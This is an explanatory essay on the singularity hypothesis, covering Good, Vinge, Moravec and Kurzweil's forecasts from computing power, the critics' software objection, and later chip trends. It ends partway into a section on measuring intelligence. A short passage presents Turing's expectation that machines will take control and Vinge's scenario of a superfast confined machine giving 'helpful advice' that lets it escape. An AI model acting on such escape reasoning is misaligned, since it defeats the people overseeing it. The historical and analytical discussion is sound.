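# The Singularity Hypothesis and the Case Against Extrapolating from Computing Power

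## The claim that machines will surpass humans at everything

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence and breaks the continuity of human history. Intelligence here means general intelligence, the ability to perform well across many kinds of intellectual task, including unfamiliar ones. A pocket calculator is better than any human at long division but has no general intelligence. Mathematicians proposed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. Its best-known later defenders, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted when the singularity would happen by extrapolating the growth of computing power, and critics have disputed that inference ever since.

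### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician and computing pioneer that his friend Stanislaw Ulam published the year after his death. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how the ever faster progress of technology, and the changes it was making in human life, gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but the wording is Ulam's. The sentence is about technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

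The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from Irving John Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined it as one that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each generation doing more of the work on the next.

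Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The closing section of the same paper repeats this claim without the condition.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but did not base this on projections of chip speed. By Good's figure, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, and they work in parallel to an extent that no computer of the time approached. Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel" too, most likely a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment. Good did link ability to resources in one remark, suggesting that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, it was fairly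 probable that a machine at double the cost would be ultraintelligent.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with von Neumann's term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four ways technology might produce a greater-than-human intellect: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend heavily on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and largely because of this trend, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years.

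Vinge argued that once minds greater than human drive progress, it will speed up, including progress in making still greater minds. He compared this to evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to open a comparable gap over humans. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches, and he suspected that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress of that sort.

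Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "superhuman". A mind equivalent to a human one but running much faster would have "weak superhumanity", while "strong superhumanity" would require a better kind of mind. As an illustration, he doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life, but he thought the outcome might be different if the mind were rewired before it was sped up.

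### A quantity, accelerating growth and a discontinuity

By the 2000s "singularity" had several meanings. In a scheme that appears on the online forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the writers into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon beyond which nobody can predict (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume of essays by supporters and critics, Eden, Moor and colleagues found that all the accounts involve acceleration in some quantity and a discontinuity in human history. The philosopher David Thorstad turned this into a three-part definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). A singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, specifies a quantity, predicts that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and predicts that this growth will lead to a discontinuity.

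Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, later listed superintelligence as a separate component and noted that the earlier definition had taken it as implied. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some authors have enhanced human beings in mind, but the dispute over computing power is about machines.

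Writers on the singularity have focused on the growth of very different quantities. Good wrote about intelligence, while Kurzweil charted calculations per second for a fixed sum of money. Others have used the total output of goods and services, and the physicist Eric Chaisson used the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Growth in one of these quantities doesn't by itself establish growth in another, so a forecast of intelligence based on calculations per dollar needs a further premise connecting the two. Thorstad's subject is the general intelligence of artificial agents.

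Eden and colleagues trace the use of "singularity" for this discontinuity more to black holes than to mathematics. An outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon, and in the metaphor, people cannot foresee what will follow the arrival of superintelligence. Supporters usually take superintelligence to mean intelligence far above the human level. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who discusses a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

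That leaves accelerating growth, where much depends on the shape of the curve. A convenient way to compare shapes is by how long each further doubling takes. In the table, A is the quantity, t is time, k is a positive constant and dA/dt is the rate at which A changes.

| Growth | Rate of change | Time for each further doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | dA/dt = k/t | Lengthens by an ever larger factor |
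| Linear | dA/dt = k | Twice as long as the last |
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | Always the same |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA², or another power above 1 | Shorter each time; half as long for A² |
| Logistic | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | Nearly constant at first; no doubling is left once A passes half the ceiling K |

Compound interest is a familiar example of exponential growth. Thorstad points out that whether such growth accelerates depends on the measure. The absolute gain rises every year, but the percentage gain, which is what "growth rate" usually means, stays fixed. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use growth that is faster than exponential.

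Models of the singularity usually assume hyperbolic growth. If a quantity doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, the intervals add up to twenty-four months, and the quantity doubles infinitely many times within that span. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity of the curve. If dA/dt = kA² and the starting value is A₀, then A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), and the asymptote is at t = 1/(kA₀). In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad quotes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

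Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats the asymptote as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality at some earlier date, though it may fit well across a large range of ability before then. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential and still have no asymptote, as in the equation dA/dt = A log A. Its doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. The sum of that series has no upper limit, so the curve never becomes infinite at a finite date.

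Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, like that of a population filling its habitat. While A is small compared with the ceiling K, the term A/K has little effect and the curve looks exponential, but it later flattens. World population is a famous case in which the shape of growth was misjudged. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the long-run trend with a hyperbola that went to infinity in 2026. The 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the total levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

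### Four claims that are easy to run together

The most modest reading of "machines will surpass humans" is that machines will match people at many tasks but not all, which is not, strictly, surpassing them.

A bolder claim is that for each task there will be some machine that does it better than any human. One program might play the best chess, another might translate best and a third might design the best bridges, while none of them could do the others' tasks. Good's definition requires much more: a single machine that is better than every human at every intellectual task at once. The two claims differ only in whether "for every task" comes before or after "there is a machine", and people easily confuse them. A system can also be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, a pattern known as an uneven profile, so a long list of tasks at which machines outperform humans does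 not show that any single machine outperforms humans at all of them.

Machine dominance, a state in which machines rather than humans largely determine what happens, is a further claim beyond superior ability. Alan Turing moved from superior ability to dominance within a few lines in 1951. He thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should therefore expect them "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of early ideas.

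Good treated a machine's ability and its obedience as separate matters, at least where he made docility a condition. A docile machine could be better than people at everything and still do what they wanted. Vinge did not believe this would happen. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Vinge and the engineer Eric Drexler both took superior ability for granted but disagreed about control. Drexler had proposed holding superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and using their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner will come up with "helpful advice" that also allows the prisoner to escape.

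### From computing power to dominance

Compute is the number of elementary calculations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train or run an AI system. It depends on how fast the chips are, how many there are and how long they run. Moore's law, which concerns only the chips, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, described an early form of the trend in 1965. Hardware extrapolation means forecasting machine intelligence by extending a trend in computing power to a level thought sufficient to produce it.

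Eden and colleagues call the general form of this reasoning the "Argument from Acceleration". Its premises are that technological progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades, and that if it does, it will transform bodies, minds, societies and economies. The conclusion is that the transformation is likely. An argument that starts from computing power and ends with machines in charge requires more proof, and needs five steps.

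1. Computing power keeps growing. Moore's law is the traditional support for this. Compute can also grow because companies buy more chips or run them for longer.

2. It reaches a sufficient level. The usual yardstick is the human brain, and estimates of what a brain does vary enormously. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, a minority held that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case, by Vinge's reckoning, the shortfall might be ten orders of magnitude.

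3. That level yields ability. A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, and somebody has to write it or find a method of training that produces it. Improvement in such methods, so that the same compute gives a more capable system, is called algorithmic progress. Vinge expected this part to be tricky and full of false starts, and so expected intelligent machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Researchers now also have scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its training compute.

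4. The ability covers all domains. A gain in one skill has to bring gains in the others, or else engineers have to produce each of them separately. The carrying over of a gain to abilities that nobody directly trained is called transfer. With little of it, more compute may simply make an uneven profile more uneven.

5. Superiority becomes dominance. Machines that are better than people at everything also have to end up deciding what happens, whether because people hand decisions to them or because people can no longer prevent it.

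Good's intelligence explosion is a feedback loop that can run through this chain. Machines able to do research might design better chips, which would speed up the growth of computing power, or find better training methods, which would produce more capable machines with the same chips. A forecaster can ignore the loop and rely on the hardware trend alone, or use the trend only to estimate when the loop will begin.

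The dispute is over which of the five steps hold. Someone may accept that computers will match the brain in raw power but deny that anyone will soon know how to program them. Someone else may expect machines to outdo every human in mathematics but remain poor at much else. One can also consistently expect full superintelligence and think, as Drexler did, that people could keep it under control.

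## Forecasts from chip speed and the software objection, 1988–2011

In the 1970s most artificial intelligence researchers did not think they were short of computing power. John McCarthy, who had named the field and was Moravec's adviser, wrote in many essays that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes coming to the opposite view while writing programs that estimated depth from pairs of camera images. The laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even this in real time, and vision is only part of what a nervous system does.

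By 1974 Moravec had compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second. The computers available to AI researchers managed about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), a millionth of that. He thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still estimated ten years and expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded such a project. Moravec then used the trend in prices to estimate when that much computing power would be cheap, and he set out the argument in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

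### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The best-known version of the calculation is from ten years later. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. That gave him a rough exchange rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. About a million fibres leave the retina through the optic nerve, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. So the retina's work comes to

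1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last multiplication is the doubtful one, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much useful computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons, which by his later account gave 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the 1998 figure. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper would give a still lower answer. With 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the ratio is only 1,000, which makes the brain equivalent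 to one trillion instructions per second. Scaling by volume instead of neuron count can therefore change the result a hundredfold.

The estimate also assumes very efficient software. At 100 million MIPS, each neuron gets about 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since it can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. The programs would instead have to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. In 1998 such programs existed for edge detection but not for most of what the brain does.

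Moravec checked his estimate against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips matched a general-purpose machine of about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured how efficiently a grandmaster's brain plays chess, so Moravec could have explained a ratio of one in three hundred the same way.

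Moravec had a more general reason for treating hardware as the bottleneck. From 1960 to 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he blames shrinking budgets for this. Researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so spending per machine fell as fast as computing became cheaper. Around 1990 the power available to AI programs began to double every year, and soon machines were reading printed text, recognising speech and driving long distances.

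The timing fits Moravec's view, though programming methods were changing in the same years. Moravec thought the new methods depended on the extra power. In his example of software for reading printed characters, programmers using 10-MIPS computers built the detectors for parts of letters by hand, while computers above 100 MIPS could run programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples. He expected learning to replace hand-coding as programs outgrew what programmers could adjust themselves. He also expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor, to do the training, and the results to be copied into many robots. His answer to the question of where the software would come from held up better than most others of the time.

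### How much an error in the brain estimate matters

By Moravec's own account, his forecasts changed as follows.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About twenty years later |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
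| *Robot* (1998) | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's computing requirement rose tenfold and his price limit fell tenfold. He therefore needed a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but his forecast date hardly moved because prices had been falling faster than he had expected.

Nobody knew the brain's computing power to within a factor of ten, but forecasters could be relaxed about this because, with exponential growth, even a large error moves the date by only a few years. If the brain's computing power is ten times higher than estimated, matching it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as it seemed to in the late 1990s, the delay is about three years and four months.

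The doubling time matters more. Moravec put the typical AI computer of 1998 at 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. Machines would get there around 2016 if their speed doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years. This arithmetic doesn't apply to software, because if nobody knows how to write the program, the delay can't be measured in doublings.

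Carlsmith (2020) revisited the brain estimate for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts. He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one calculation on a pair of numbers. The method he trusted most was to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He found answers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. Overall, he thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is required.

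Moravec's 10¹⁴ is inside Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, as far as instructions and floating-point operations are comparable. But Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from a part of the brain, because the retina may differ too much from the rest of the brain and it is uncertain how much computing would fully reproduce even the retina. Estimates based on some recent neural-network models of retinal cells were higher, though he considered these weak evidence. The range spans a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, which is thirteen years at one doubling a year and nearly twenty-seven at one every two years.

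Carlsmith also warned that a computer with enough FLOP/s could still lack the memory, or fast enough access to it, to do what a brain does. His figures are for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. ResNet-152, an image classifier in his report, takes about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. A computer performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would label the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second but need more than a day to do the training.

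### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec extrapolated the price of computing, and Kurzweil claimed to have found the law behind that trend and many others. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the idea that evolutionary processes, including technology, use the products of each stage to create the next, as when engineers design new computers with existing ones. Progress therefore speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which speeds up progress further.

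Kurzweil argued that any single method of computing, which he called a "paradigm", improves along an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. But by his count, integrated circuits were already the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each new paradigm had taken over as the one before it reached its limits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

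Kurzweil supported the law with a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers and N the spending on computing. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing power in use:

dW/dt = c × N × W, where c is a constant.

If N is constant, W and V grow exponentially. If N grows exponentially, they grow as the exponential of an exponential, which Kurzweil called "double exponential" growth. The model's weak assumption is that knowledge grows in step with computing power. It has no term for researchers, and it does not allow for ideas becoming harder to find, which economists later showed had been happening with chips.

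For data, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars. The doubling time had shrunk from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. The curve he fitted gives

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This is one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. By the 2020s, computing power on the curve doubles in less than a year.

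Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but on this curve $1,000 would still buy that much computing power around 2023. Kurzweil said that errors of orders of magnitude would move the date by only a few years, with a factor of 100 moving it by about six.

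Price and speed are measurable, and Moravec's separate chart of 150 computers also shows the doubling time falling to one year by the late 1990s. But Kurzweil gave no rule for choosing his 49 machines, and both men drew their curves at the end of a decade of unusually fast improvement. The wider law has much weaker support. Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century would therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, but there is no unit for counting such progress. His statement that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it is a judgement about history and cannot be plotted like a price.

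Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and considered the software even more important. One route he described was to train large neural networks until they could read and then let them read all the world's literature. The route he found most compelling was to copy the design of the brain from ever more detailed scans, eventually made from the inside by robots the size of blood cells. He expected such robots to be practical by 2030.

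In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that the software would arrive in time. The research project AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He claimed that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of brain data were doubling about as fast, and that researchers were turning new data into working models without much delay. From this he inferred that understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially. AI Impacts pointed out that he never compared this growth with the growth of hardware or converted it into years, so he had not shown that the software would be ready when the hardware was. Doubling the amount of brain data also does not necessarily double understanding of the brain.

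### "Not a pixie dust"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, had attacked this part of the forecast before the book appeared. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers were hardly getting better at writing software while computers got much faster. He granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but argued that large programs were brittle. A small fault could stop the whole system, and each new version had to work with old code that was impractical to replace.

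Lanier gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. In about 1990 it took an hour. Ten years later he had to leave it running overnight, even on a far faster laptop. He had many more files by then, and the capacity of his disk had grown faster than the speed of its connection to the processor.

He also gave the mathematical reason that, for many problems, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a computer four times as fast can handle only twice as much data in the same time. If the work doubles with every added item, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these difficulties "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

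Some technologists hoped that software would evolve by itself on fast enough machines. Lanier replied that more than a decade of work on evolving programs had produced isolated successes but no general improvement. In every case he knew, the parts of a system that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs, for example, adapt to new drugs within years but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

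Chess, the showcase for raw speed, gives an idea of how much performance improves as computers get faster. On Moravec's chart, computer chess ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 23 doublings, so each came with an average gain of some 80 rating points, enough to score about 62 percent against the previous version. Moravec acknowledged that part of the gain came from better ideas. Exponential growth in speed thus produced steady, roughly linear gains in rating, in a game for which programmers already had a search method that could use the speed.

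In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked prominent technologists and scientists about the singularity. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to expect one. He wrote that processing power is "not a pixie dust" that solves every problem, and that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it will happen. His examples included jet packs and underwater cities, which people had pictured when he was a child. Gordon Moore, whose observation the forecasts relied on, was also sceptical.

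Pinker's answer was a few lines long. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the full argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay in *Technology Review* in October 2011. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from it and from Kurzweil's reply. Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's laws are statements about past rates of progress and "will work until they don't". They argued that a singularity around 2045 would require better software as well as better hardware, since running existing programs faster would not make them smarter. They added that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which researchers had barely begun to acquire.

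Allen and Greaves doubted that this understanding would arrive on a schedule. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they describe scientific progress as irregular, with unpredictable flashes of insight between long stretches of slow laboratory work. They also thought progress gets harder, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". Evolution has shaped each circuit in the brain for its own purpose, they wrote, so a brain is nothing like a computer chip with billions of identical transistors, and closer study keeps revealing more variation. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling quoted their central passage and thought the brake also applied to cancer research and macroeconomics.

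Copying a brain from scans would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights their comparison with birds. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because that also requires knowing how the parts work together.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lays out the argument in steps. Getting the software would require understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered each unlikely by 2045. They dismissed building from scratch because AI research seemed far from the goal and was not improving exponentially, and because the complexity brake would slow it too. AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to settle the question. Their claims that progress was slow and the goal distant did not show that the software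 would take more than 34 years, and neither side had a measure of progress in brain science or AI.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days, in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay and seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, although the title of Allen's essay played on it. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer critics who thought that Moore's law would end, that software was not advancing or that the brain was too complicated.

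Kurzweil answered the objection that his law is not a physical law by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics, which also describe the combined result of many unpredictable events. The path of one gas molecule is unpredictable, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. Similarly, individual technology projects are unpredictable, but the overall price of computing falls smoothly. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a gas owes its predictability to an enormous number of molecules moving almost independently under fixed conditions. The chip industry has a few large companies, which share suppliers and run into the same physical limits at about the same time.

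Kurzweil answered Allen's point that trends can stop by saying that Allen had confused a single paradigm with the longer trend. Engineers stopped shrinking vacuum tubes when they could shrink them no further, but by then the pressure to find a replacement had produced the transistor. This is a fair account of computing up to 2011, but it doesn't guarantee that a replacement will be ready every time.

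Kurzweil denied that software was standing still. He cited a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which gave an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example shows that software can improve faster than hardware on a well-defined problem. However, Allen and Greaves were asking for programs that could do new kinds of things, and solving an old problem faster is not evidence that software can do so.

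Kurzweil argued that the brain must be highly repetitive, with around a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex. If every circuit had its own separate design, the full description would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design has to come from the genome, which by his estimate holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain. Learning adds a great deal of information, he said, but AI systems can learn too.

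This is a good reply to the claim that every structure has its own design, but it does not show that the design is easy to find. A short program can be very hard to discover, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain.

Finally, Kurzweil said that he had never proposed to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted researchers to work out how types of neurons and larger modules process information and then borrow those methods. He added that much of AI had already progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. This remark undermined Allen and Greaves's central premise, but Kurzweil did not develop it. Cannon (2011) made it his whole objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, though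 he expected scanning technology to make that possible.

### What happened to chips

Both hardware forecasts relied on a trend that was already breaking when Allen and Greaves wrote. For decades, transistors had become faster as they shrank. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard explained why this did not overheat the chip. Smaller transistors can run on a lower voltage, so the power per square millimetre stays about the same. This stopped working around 2005, because transistors had become so small that lowering the voltage further let too much current leak. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stalled at three to four billion. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors had reached only about six billion.

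The number of transistors kept rising. Intel's Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million, and Nvidia's V100 of 2017, a chip for AI and scientific computing, had 21 billion. The count doubled about every 21 months, partly because the V100 is a much larger chip. Designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. Many programs gain little from this because each step has to wait for the one before it, but neural networks gain a great deal because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which a chip can split into thousands of separate pieces. Good's guess that an intelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel" has held up well.

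The stall hurt Kurzweil's forecast more than Moravec's. Kurzweil had explained that every 24 months engineers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip and the circuits also ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled every two years, or doubled every year. After about 2005, the gains in circuit speed mostly ended. From 2005 to 2023, doubling every year would have multiplied computing power by about 262,000, compared with 512 for doubling every two years.

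Kurzweil's curve can be roughly checked against Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, a little under $1,000 in the money of 2000. The card performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second at standard precision and about four times as many at the lower precision that neural networks tolerate. The curve predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2023, so the card is between 60 and 240 times too slow. Kurzweil had already assumed cheap special circuits for neural-network calculations, so appealing to special chips does not remove the shortfall. He also expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon, which did not happen.

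Moravec had predicted 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030. The graphics card just about reaches this speed at standard precision and easily passes it at low precision, some years early. The match depends on what counts as an instruction. A graphics card reaches such speeds only on work that splits into many identical pieces, and on ordinary programs a desktop computer of the same year was more than a hundred times slower than Moravec's figure. He also wrongly expected components that exploit quantum interference to start replacing conventional transistors after about ten years.

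### Machines at Moravec's figure

IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations per second on the standard test in 2005, long before home computers did, but no leap in machine intelligence followed. Moravec had foreseen this. He thought that nobody would use such an expensive machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, and that AI would have to wait for cheap computing. In any case, nobody in 2005 had a program that could have made the machine think like a person.

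Hardware became cheaper, and from 2017 a university laboratory could match Moravec's figure with a single chip, the V100, which Carlsmith lists at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for around $10,000. AI programs of that year could beat the best human players at Go and classify photographs about as accurately as people, but they could not hold a sensible conversation for long, write a useful program from a description or tidy a room. The hardware had reached the human level by Moravec's measure while AI still lacked human ability in most areas, so the critics were right that computing power does not produce intelligence by itself.

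But a V100, released in 2017, can run small language models from 2024 that converse, translate and write simple programs far better than any system that existed when the chip came out. Because the hardware is the same, the whole improvement on that chip comes from software. This supports Lanier and Pinker's argument that new ideas were needed. It also suggests that Moravec's estimate was not absurdly low, at least for abilities that involve language.

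The new software was built from scratch, the route that Allen and Greaves had dismissed most quickly. Its makers trained neural networks on large amounts of data and had no theory of human cognition to work from. Allen and Greaves were wrong about the need for such a theory, but they were right that software does not improve just because chips do, and largely right about brain science. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with the hope of simulating a whole human brain within a decade, and closed in 2023 without having done so. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion. If human-level software had needed a scientific understanding of the brain first, it would still be very far off. But engineers could produce abilities that they did not know how to explain,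 and they still only partly understand how the resulting systems work.

Kurzweil deserves little credit for the method he favoured. His main argument that the software would arrive on time depended on scanning and copying the brain, and brain scans contributed almost nothing to language models. He did mention neural networks that would learn by reading, and in 2001 he expected computers to understand what they read by the second decade of the century, which was only a few years too early. Of the early forecasters, Moravec came closest to describing what happened. He described large computers learning from examples and other machines running copies of the result.

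## Whether intelligence is one quantity, 2007–2019

Moravec and Kurzweil could extrapolate trends in computing power because it has a unit of measurement, but intelligence has no agreed unit. The claim that machines will become more intelligent than humans in all domains might describe one quantity that grows, or many separate abilities that would each have to pass the human level.

### A formula for general intelligence

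The most ambitious proposal for a single measure is from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter works on the mathematical theory of learning. They looked for what expert definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, this becomes

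Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), where the sum runs over all environments μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, which can be anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that responds to the agent's actions.
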